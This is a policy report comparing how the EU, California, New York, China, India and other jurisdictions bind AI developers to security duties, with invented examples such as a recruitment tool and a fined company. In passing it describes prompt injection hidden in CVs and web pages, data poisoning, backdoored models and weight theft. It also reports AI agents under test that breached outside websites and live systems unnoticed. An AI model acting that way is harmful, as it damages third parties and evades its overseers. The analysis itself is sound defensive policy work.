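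A panel of experts convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November 2026 that the state set its own security standards while referring to national and international ones, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also recommended that the state license the auditors who test AI models. These are proposals for legislation, but they show how a state could give a voluntary standard legal effect without writing one from scratch. In the EU, the Commission could do the equivalent by citing a voluntary standard as a harmonised standard.

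### Where the evidence is too thin for a firm test

The quality of a security test depends on what is known about the attacks it covers. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* describes the evidence as uneven on prompt injection, the misuse of agents, model poisoning and the security of connected tools. A new standard would be most useful for these problems, which are among those that distinguish AI security from ordinary software security, but the evidence on them is also the weakest.

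ETSI's Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks. It does not specify which attacks, how many attempts the system should survive, or what failure rate is acceptable. If an office assistant resists 500 known prompt injections in an assessor's test, attackers will still try others. Prompt-injection methods are becoming easier to automate and reuse, and some can be adapted to work on different models. The essay therefore argues for evaluations that imitate attackers who keep changing their methods, and for benchmarks that countries share. Until such tests exist, an assessor can confirm that a company tested its system, but has no agreed way to decide whether the system is secure enough.

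Frequent updates add to the problem because a test result from January may not hold for the version customers use in March. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. In a separate specification, TS 104 008, ETSI (2026) accepts that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing, and sets out a method for automated, continuous assessment. This method would detect when a system gets worse on an existing measure, but it cannot supply measures where none exist yet.

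Defenders can fairly reply that EN 304 223 is a baseline. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. Assessors already know how to check hashes, access controls and model inventories, and the lack of good tests for prompt injection is no reason to omit them. The objection is much stronger when conformity is treated as proof that a system is secure. A company could meet most of the provisions by keeping good records and following sound procedures, and still sell an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a web page.

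### Whether ordinary cybersecurity is enough

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, doubts that the main problem is new. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) discusses a series of incidents in which AI systems under test breached outside websites, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI research, and the website of Australia's healthcare system. McKinney and Python argue that the developers could and should have prevented the breaches with longstanding security practices, and that most of the incidents went unnoticed for a long time because the developers monitored their tests poorly.

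Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) had made the same case two months earlier in *EFF to Lawmakers*. Relying on the published investigations of the Hugging Face breach, they wrote that stronger monitoring and sandboxing (running a program in an isolated environment) would have prevented or limited the breach.

The technology trade association ITI, like EFF, wants policymakers to use existing cybersecurity standards and controls where these are already sufficient, according to MeriTalk's *ITI Unveils New AI Security Policy Recommendations*. Guidance on AI agents from the US and its allies similarly places the risks within established cybersecurity frameworks, National Law Review reports. Even the UK government describes its AI code as an addendum to its general code for software.

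Much of EN 304 223 would fit in any security standard, including its provisions on access control, patching, incident planning and staff training. Only some provisions are specific to AI, such as limiting how fast customers can query a model to make it harder to reverse engineer, or logging changes to the system prompt.

But in each of EFF's examples, the AI system was the intruder, and a better enclosure would have contained it. Data poisoning and prompt injection reach a model through material that its developer or user chose to give it. A sandbox does not stop a model from learning from a poisoned web page that its developer chose to collect. The incidents are good evidence that ordinary security practice would have prevented some of the most serious recent failures, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop attacks on the model itself. *Establishing the shared foundations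 for collective AI security* holds that AI security has to go beyond traditional methods to address those attacks.

EN 304 223 would have only partly helped with the failures EFF describes. It requires developers to keep separate environments for development and for tuning models, with technical controls and no more access than necessary, which is close to what EFF means by sandboxing. But it only recommends analysing the logs, which might have revealed the breaches sooner. If EFF is right, some of the world's largest technology companies already had the relevant advice and did not follow it, so they might well have ignored another voluntary document too. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues therefore ask lawmakers to close the gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

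## Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is the fullest example of the legislative approach, with security duties, a regulator and fines in a single statute. It sets separate duties for AI systems with uses that the EU considers high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. A company that trains such a model and sells a recruitment tool built on it will have both sets of duties. The Commission can already enforce the duties on the model, while those on the recruitment tool start in December 2027.

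### High-risk systems and Article 15

A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes in Annex III to the Act, which include biometric identification, recruitment, credit scoring and the administration of justice. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain other EU laws, as many medical devices do. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this second group. For example, software used only for convenience or performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. The Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the regulation requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law by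 August 2028.

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently, throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and by which metrics. To be robust, the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which may involve a backup or fail-safe plan. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that the system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

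Cybersecurity under Article 15 means resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The article lists several AI-specific attacks and weaknesses and requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. The table gives invented examples for a recruitment tool.

| What Article 15 names | What it could look like |
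|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone plants records in the training data so that the tool favours CVs with a certain phrase |
| Model poisoning | The maker builds the tool on a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | An applicant formats a CV so that the tool misreads weak qualifications as strong ones |
| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider queries the tool until it reveals details of people whose CVs were in the training data |
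| Model flaws | An outsider discovers that a meaningless string of characters always raises the score |

The duty is worded generally enough that it very probably covers prompt injection, even though the list does not name it. For example, a job applicant who hides instructions to the model in a CV is supplying an input designed to cause a mistake.

The words "where appropriate" give the provider some discretion. A company that trains a system only on its own closely guarded records could reasonably spend less on detecting poisoned data than one that collects CVs from the open web. It would still have to meet the separate requirements on training data in Article 10 and the Act's other requirements on logging and monitoring.

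Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. This requirement does not mention cybersecurity, although "any other relevant performance metrics" may cover it.

### General-purpose models and Article 55

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The European Commission can also designate models below the computing threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as their capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

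The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 has a different purpose from the one in Article 15. A recruitment tool must be secure mainly to protect the applicants it is used to assess, while a very capable general-purpose model must be secure because a thief could use it against people who have never dealt with its developer. This may explain why Article 55 mentions physical infrastructure and Article 15 does not. But Article 55 names no particular attacks and has no equivalent of Article 15's duty to make a system perform consistently.

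It is less clear how far the duty protects a model before release. The Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that the duty did not yet cover weights stolen during training, though the Commission already expects providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

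The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to a model's entire lifecycle. Signatories make ten commitments. They commit to write a framework for managing systemic risk, identify each model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. They then take safety measures, which concern the model's behaviour, and security measures, which protect the model from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. They also commit to report on each model to the AI Office, assign responsibility within the company, report serious incidents and keep further records.

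The security commitment repeats the word "adequate" from Article 55, but signatories also commit to setting a goal that names the attackers their measures must withstand. They must also consider security when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For example, a developer that concluded its model was safe to offer behind filters would have to consider what could happen if someone stole the weights and ran the model without the filters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

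### What signing the Code changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta was not on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers can sign at any time, and those without a systemic-risk model may adopt the Safety and Security chapter voluntarily.

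Article 55 binds both Meta and OpenAI if they provide models with systemic risk. Signing the Code changes how a company shows that it complies. A signatory can rely on the Code to do so. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this. A company that has not signed has to persuade the Commission that its own measures are adequate. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

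The Omnibus states, however, that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not give signatories a presumption of compliance. The Commission could therefore accept that a company had followed the Code and still, in principle, find that it had breached Article 55. Only a harmonised standard would create that presumption, and Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code only until such a standard is published.

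### The calendar after the Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties but did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that enforcement begins a year later for models already on the market when the rules took effect.

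| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 starts to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement extends to general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to systems with the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to high-risk systems in regulated products |
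| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

In October 2026, no provider of a recruitment tool can be in breach of Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Commission has had its powers over the most advanced models for two months. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where these talks are not enough.

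### How large a fine can be

Article 99 sets the fines for high-risk systems. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* puts the maximum fine for breaching providers' obligations at EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximums of EUR 35 million or 7% for prohibited practices and EUR 7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. National authorities impose most of these fines. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to EUR 15 million or 3%.

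Suppose that an invented company, Tarnwick, had a worldwide turnover of EUR 2 billion last year. It kept the weights of a systemic-risk model on a server that former contractors could still reach, and one of them copied the files. The Commission finds that Tarnwick was negligent and its security inadequate. The ceiling is the larger of these two amounts:

- 3% of turnover: 0.03 × EUR 2,000 million = EUR 60 million
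- the fixed amount: EUR 15 million

Tarnwick could therefore pay up to EUR 60 million. The fine might be much lower, because the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. The Commission could also require Tarnwick to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which might cost the company more than the fine but would not recover the stolen copy.

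The two amounts are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A company with a turnover of EUR 100 million could be fined 15% of that under Article 101. Under Article 99, small and medium-sized companies face whichever amount is lower, and the European Union extended this rule in the Omnibus to "small mid-caps", the next size up. If that company qualified, it would risk at most EUR 3 million for an insecure recruitment tool. Article 101 contains no such concession, presumably because a small developer's model can do as much harm as a large one's.

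The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its orders about a high-risk system under its supervision. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about EUR 274,000 a day for Tarnwick.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Many high-risk systems will also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation on the security of "products with digital elements". These are, broadly, hardware and software products that can connect to a device or a network, most of which do not involve AI. The Act excludes some products that have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

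A recruitment tool that employers install on their own computers would fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Legislators wanted to spare its maker from proving the same thing twice, so the tool is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the tool and the maker's processes meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. This applies only to the extent that the Article 15 requirements are covered by the maker's EU declaration of conformity, the document in which the maker takes responsibility for meeting the law. The European Union added the rule to the AI Act in the Omnibus to make it more visible, and says that the relationship between the two laws should not change.

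The shortcut does not cover accuracy or robustness, and a declaration that addressed passwords and patches but not data poisoning would presumably not show compliance on poisoning. It also does not help providers under Article 55.

### Harmonised standards, and the status of EN 304 223

ETSI's EN 304 223 does not give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. "EN" means only that it is a European Standard. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law, and the Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists no such law.

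A provider can still use compliance with EN 304 223 as evidence. The inventories, published hashes and test records produced under the standard would help to show that a recruitment tool was resilient to tampering, or would form part of the "alternative adequate means" that Article 55 allows. But an authority would have to judge that evidence on its merits.

CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, are drafting the standard intended for Article 15 as prEN 18282 ("pr" marks a draft). The AI Act standards, including this one, are well behind schedule, and the European Union gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Until the Official Journal cites a standard on AI cybersecurity, the Cyber Resilience Act offers makers of high-risk systems the closest thing to a presumption of conformity. For providers of general-purpose models, the Code fills that role.

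### The case for law

Supporters of legislation can argue first that it protects careful companies from being undercut. If one maker of recruitment tools pays to have its training data checked for tampering and its rival does not, the rival can charge less, and employers are unlikely to see the difference. Voluntary guidance leaves the careful company with the extra cost, whereas the AI Act gives both companies the same duty. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers anyone who places AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, so an American or Chinese developer cannot lawfully undercut a European one there by neglecting security.

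Regulators can also use the law to obtain information that a company would not publish in a G7 report. Article 55 requires the authorities to keep what they obtain confidential, including trade secrets, so a developer has much less reason to withhold its access logs or network plans when the Commission demands them.

Officials can also carry out on-site inspections for some high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and those built into very large online platforms. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. An inspector who suspected that former contractors still had access to a server could ask to see the list of accounts.

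According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to think that a company has breached the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. Unlike OECD mediation, an investigation by the authority is not optional for the company.

There is some evidence that the law influenced companies before anyone could enforce it. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, and that its talks with them since 2025 are meant to improve how they manage systemic risk. But the Commission is describing its own work, and it gives no example of a developer that strengthened its security as a result.

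### Late standards and high costs

The Omnibus is the best evidence against the legislative approach. It acknowledges that the Act has brought a heavier compliance burden than expected, because standards were late and member states were slow to set up the bodies that assess and supervise companies. A duty to be "appropriately" secure costs more when nobody has specified what that involves, since each company has to pay lawyers and engineers to work it out. The Omnibus gives no figure for these costs, so it is hard to know how much a published standard would save.

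The new dates are fixed, and the legislators told the Commission to have standards or other support ready in time, but there is no guarantee that it will. If prEN 18282 is still unfinished in late 2027, companies will have to comply without it or ask for another delay, and the previous delay came only days before the deadline.

For some systems, the delay will also continue after the duties start. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before then, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A credit-scoring system first sold in November 2027 could stay outside Article 15 for years, unless its maker intended it for public authorities. The rule spares companies from rebuilding products that were lawful when they designed them, but it also gives them a reason to put off significant redesigns,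 including ones that would make a system more secure.

Legislators have tried to lower the cost in other ways. Small companies and small mid-caps can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify in which cases makers of regulated products can skip parts of the Act, including Article 15, because another EU law protects people equally well. These changes should help a small firm with one recruitment tool, for which the objection about cost is strongest. The objection is weaker for Article 55, which applies to a small number of providers of the most advanced models, most of which can probably afford to guard their weights.

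### General wording

Critics of the legislative approach can also argue that the Act's main security terms are as vague as the OECD's. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares Articles 15 and 55 with machine learning research and finds legal challenges and shortcomings in both articles. One difficulty is that a model can behave as expected on "safe" test data and then fail on slightly altered inputs, which may come from an attacker or from changes in the world since the developers collected the data. A provider required to make its system "perform consistently" needs to know which alterations count and how much failure is tolerable, but Article 15 specifies neither.

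The law's vagueness can be defended as deliberate, because experts can revise standards and codes without a new law. That defence is sound in principle, but the standards for high-risk AI systems are not ready, and there is still no agreed test for prompt injection to include in them.

Vague wording has a different effect in a statute than in voluntary guidance. A company that follows the OECD's guidance decides for itself what "robust" means, but under Article 55 the Commission decides whether security is adequate. A provider that chooses a convenient interpretation therefore risks having the Commission reject it. A cautious provider may do more than the minimum, or use the compliance dialogues to ask what the Commission expects.

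The Commission takes a risk too, because it can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a company that followed a defensible reading of "adequate" will argue that its breach was neither. The dispute could end in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Developers might learn more about what Article 55 requires from the court's judgment than from the article itself.

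## How far other countries compel security

Outside the EU, governments that legally require security mostly do so for a few companies or a few kinds of event, and leave the rest to guidance. California, for example, requires the largest developers to keep promises they write themselves. India has binding rules on reporting attacks, but its detailed checks for AI systems are guidelines for auditors.

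### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, and then convened a working group to devise a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). On 29 September 2025 he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

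According to the findings at the start of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers had already voluntarily adopted "frontier AI frameworks", but not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. A framework is a company's written procedure for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

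The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only a "large frontier developer", whose revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, has to publish a framework. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a framework, though it would still have to publish a short report when it released the model.

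A large developer's framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but the developer must comply with its own framework. If it promised to limit access to 50 named employees and then let in 500, the state could take it to court. This gives a cautious company a reason to publish as few specifics as it can, because a vague promise is harder to break.

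California's SB 53 applies to developers as soon as they start training a large enough model, so its security duty clearly covers weights stolen before release. The EU's AI Act is unclear about this period. SB 53 is otherwise much narrower than the AI Act. It does not mention data poisoning or prompt injection, and it has no equivalent of the EU's rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools.

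The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If a developer wrote that it followed ETSI's voluntary standard EN 304 223, the standard would become part of a framework the developer must follow.

California's evidence comes mainly from what developers publish. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity. They must justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. SB 53 gives officials no power to inspect a server room or test a model, whereas the European Commission's AI Office can do so in some cases.

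Employees may fill part of that gap. An engineer responsible for managing safety risks who saw model weights on an unprotected server could compare this with the developer's published framework, which an outsider could not do. The developer may not retaliate against staff in such roles who have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law and report this to the Attorney General. They can sue if it does.

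Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU's 3% ceiling would be $600 million. Penalties for several violations could total more than $1 million. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to publish its report would not face a fine under it.

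Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's SB 53 as hard to update. Under the law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions each year. The paper argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

Companies, by contrast, can change their frameworks at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore lawfully withdraw a security promise it found too expensive. Defenders of the law can reply that the withdrawal would at least be public. The legislators said their aim was transparency, and acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

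### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill went further than California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill because it required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, which would have given the public some recourse against a careless developer.

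Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the Act with SB 53.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, large developers are now those with revenue above $500 million, as in California. New York also uses California's computing threshold. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial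 Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. That will include any leading chatbot sold nationwide.

The most important difference may be a new state office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the Act authorizes this office to make rules. If that authority covers security, officials could specify how developers must protect their weights without another statute.

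The federal government prefers voluntary measures, such as NIST's standards work and the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 with leading AI companies. The National Law Review notes that President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Supporters of this policy argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow American developers, and that companies can revise voluntary commitments faster than legislators can amend statutes.

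The worry about fifty sets of state rules is weaker for frontier models now that New York has copied so much from California. That worry is also an argument for one national rulebook, which could be binding. The point about speed is stronger, because California's legislators accepted that their definitions would need regular review.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. SB 53 also lets California designate a federal guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's own incident reporting rules, and a developer may then choose to follow that document instead. A developer that makes this choice and then fails to follow the guidance breaks Californian law, so voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable in a state court.

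### China

China relies more on controlling market access. The Indian business newspaper Mint notes that generative AI services there must undergo government security checks before launch. The requirement comes from interim measures that took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China, and those able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment. The measures do not cover a company that builds a model only for its own staff.

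"Security" has a wider meaning here than in the European standard, because the assessment covers what a chatbot tells its users, including politically sensitive content, as well as whether someone could tamper with it. A provider could spend heavily on its assessment without making its model's weights any harder to steal.

Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024), in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, compared rules in China, the EU and the United States that correspond to the OECD's security principle. They found that even when governments imposed the same kind of requirement, such as testing or data security, the details differed. Passing a security test in one of these places may therefore not satisfy the rules in the others.

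China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and mentions AI for the first time. Its article on AI commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision, but gives developers no specific duties. They have the same general duties as any network operator, including preventing intrusions and keeping logs for at least six months. The amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan.

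National standards supply the details. Most standards for generative AI, including those on training data, are formally recommendations. But a provider that must pass an assessment has a strong reason to prepare with the standard the authorities use. If it ignores that standard, it may be unable to launch its product, which for many companies would be worse than a fine.

### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

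South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies whose AI systems exceed a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duty covers safety in general and does not mention model weights, so companies have to infer that theft is among the risks they must manage.

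The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach. If the company ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of this size would hardly affect a leading developer, so the order itself and the publicity around it probably matter more.

Japan also has an AI statute, passed in May 2025, but it contains no penalties. It calls on companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate cases of harm and give advice. The government wanted to encourage investment in a country that had been slow to adopt AI, and thought existing laws already covered much of the harm. Security advice for companies comes mainly in guidelines.

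The UK has so far relied on its voluntary code, the European Standard based on it, and regulators that already supervise particular industries. The case for this policy is that a financial regulator understands a bank's systems better than a new AI authority would, and that a standard written with other countries can influence products made abroad. Its weakness is that developers of general-purpose models do not belong to any of those industries.

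### India

India has no general AI statute (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). The government issued a set of principles in November 2025, which the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) describes as putting "innovation over restraint".

On 4 November 2026 CERT-In, India's national agency for cyber incidents, published the much more detailed *AI Security Auditing Guidelines*, which run to 107 pages. Three weeks earlier it had disclosed that AI agents under evaluation by their developers had got into the live systems of Indian organisations. None of the victims had noticed, according to The Indian Express.

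CERT-In's guidelines apply to AI systems that organisations develop, buy or use in India, and to foreign systems that process Indian data or serve Indian users. Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) explains that an organisation scores each system from one to four on eight factors, such as how serious the possible harm is, how autonomous the system is, and whether the damage could be undone. The scores place the system in one of four tiers.

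An organisation has to rate the risk before counting its own precautions, so a good firewall does not lower the tier. Some features raise the tier whatever the total score, such as privileged access to the systems a business runs on, or the lack of a reliable way to stop the AI. An agent that could change a bank's live customer records would probably be placed in a higher tier because of its privileged access.

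| Tier | What the guidelines prescribe |
|---|---|
| Low | Self-assessment or a basic internal review |
| Moderate | Independent audit at least once a year by a firm on CERT-In's approved list |
| High | Independent audit, a fuller risk assessment and security testing |
| Critical | The same, with continuous monitoring and yearly staged attacks |

Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* adds that organisations must keep an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models, datasets, prompts and tools behind each system in use. For agents, auditors also check the risks of prompt injection and tool misuse, neither of which appears in ETSI's 72 provisions. If auditors find two or more critical problems, the organisation must be audited again within three months.

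Newspapers disagreed about whether CERT-In's guidelines bind companies. Aryan wrote in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* that companies must classify all AI systems and report all AI-related security incidents within six hours. Mint reported that the guidelines legally bind only the auditors on CERT-In's list. Hindustan Times reported that the document gives no legal basis, start date or consequence for ignoring it.

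Much of the confusion comes from CERT-In restating existing law alongside new guidance, often in the same mandatory language. The reporting deadline and the duty to keep logs for 180 days come from CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). These directions bind companies, service providers, data centres and government organisations, and reportable incidents include attacks on AI and machine-learning systems. Mondaq's *An Overview on the CERT-In Cyber Security Directions 2022* puts the maximum punishment for a breach at a year in prison, a fine of 100,000 rupees, or both. Parliament has since raised the maximum fine to 10 million rupees.

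The new measures have no such backing. In its *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (July 2025), CERT-In cited its statutory powers and declared the text binding on approved auditors and on the organisations "covered under the relevant provisions". Legal 500 points out that the 2026 document contains no equivalent statement, and considers it premature to treat every measure as enforceable. CERT-In had included such a statement little more than a year earlier, so the omission was probably deliberate. An official also told Mint that the guidelines "are for auditors to use".

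The best reading is therefore that auditors must follow the guidelines to stay on CERT-In's list, while companies that build or use AI have no direct duty to meet the new measures. Some companies will still be affected. Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* notes that businesses overseen by the Reserve Bank of India or the securities regulator already need cybersecurity audits by approved firms, and that the 2025 guidelines list AI systems among the things those firms may audit.

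If a bank uses an AI agent to approve loans, its auditor could therefore check the agent against the new guidelines, and the bank would have to explain any failures to its regulator. A games company with a similar agent might never hire an auditor. Even at the bank, staff might rate the agent as low-risk to avoid an outside audit. *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, an opinion piece in The Quint by the cybersecurity specialist Subimal Bhattacharjee, warns that an auditor may never see a system rated in the lowest tier, even though an auditor's rating overrides the organisation's own.

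Bhattacharjee wants CERT-In to issue formal directions for the two highest tiers. He also suggests that the banking, securities, insurance and telecoms regulators make the guidelines binding in their sectors, and that government buyers require audit certificates. Any of these steps would give the existing guidelines legal or contractual force without a new AI statute. Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation told Mint that non-binding guidelines generally have little effect on an industry. His warning applies more to the games company than to the bank, which must be audited.

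### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may also join the convention. Article 12 requires each party to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. These measures could include requirements for adequate quality and security throughout the lifecycle. A state could therefore satisfy the article without passing any security rule.

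The Council of Europe's AI convention binds only the states that ratify it. It takes effect after five signatories ratify, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It covers AI systems used by public authorities and by private bodies acting for them. For other companies, each state decides whether to apply the convention's principles directly or address the risks another way. The parties report on what they have done and meet to discuss it, but the convention does not impose fines.

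The table applies the five questions about bindingness to the main texts.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Force of the wording | Evidence | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Mandatory, but large developers set their own security level | Published framework and reports | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
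| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | Mandatory | Published safety protocols | New state office; Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of public services | Mandatory | Security assessment | Government regulators | Possible loss of market access |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies above a computing threshold | Mandatory | Results sent to the ministry | Ministry | Order to correct, then up to 30 million won |
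| Japan, 2025 AI statute | Companies and public bodies | A call to cooperate | No fixed form | Government | Advice |
| UK, voluntary code | Developers and operators | Mandatory only for those that opt in | Own records | Largely the company itself | No penalty |
| India, 2022 directions | Companies and public bodies | Mandatory | Incident reports and logs | CERT-In | Fine or prison |
| India, 2026 guidelines | Auditors directly, companies indirectly | Often mandatory, with no stated legal basis | Audit records | Approved auditors | None stated |
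| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Mandatory aim, free choice of means | Reports by states | The other parties | No fine |

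## Whether duties about training data can be checked

Governments agree that training data should be trustworthy, but some ask developers only for a record of where it came from. Others also ask for evidence that nobody has tampered with it, which is much harder to supply.

### Quality, privacy and tampering

Suppose a company trains a recruitment tool on two million old job applications. If clerks mislabelled thousands of them, the data is of poor quality. If the applicants never agreed to this use, the company may have a privacy problem. If a contractor added 250 records to make the tool favour applications containing a certain phrase, the contractor has tampered with the data. The company could correct the labels, get every applicant's consent and still miss the planted records, because 250 records in two million barely change any average.

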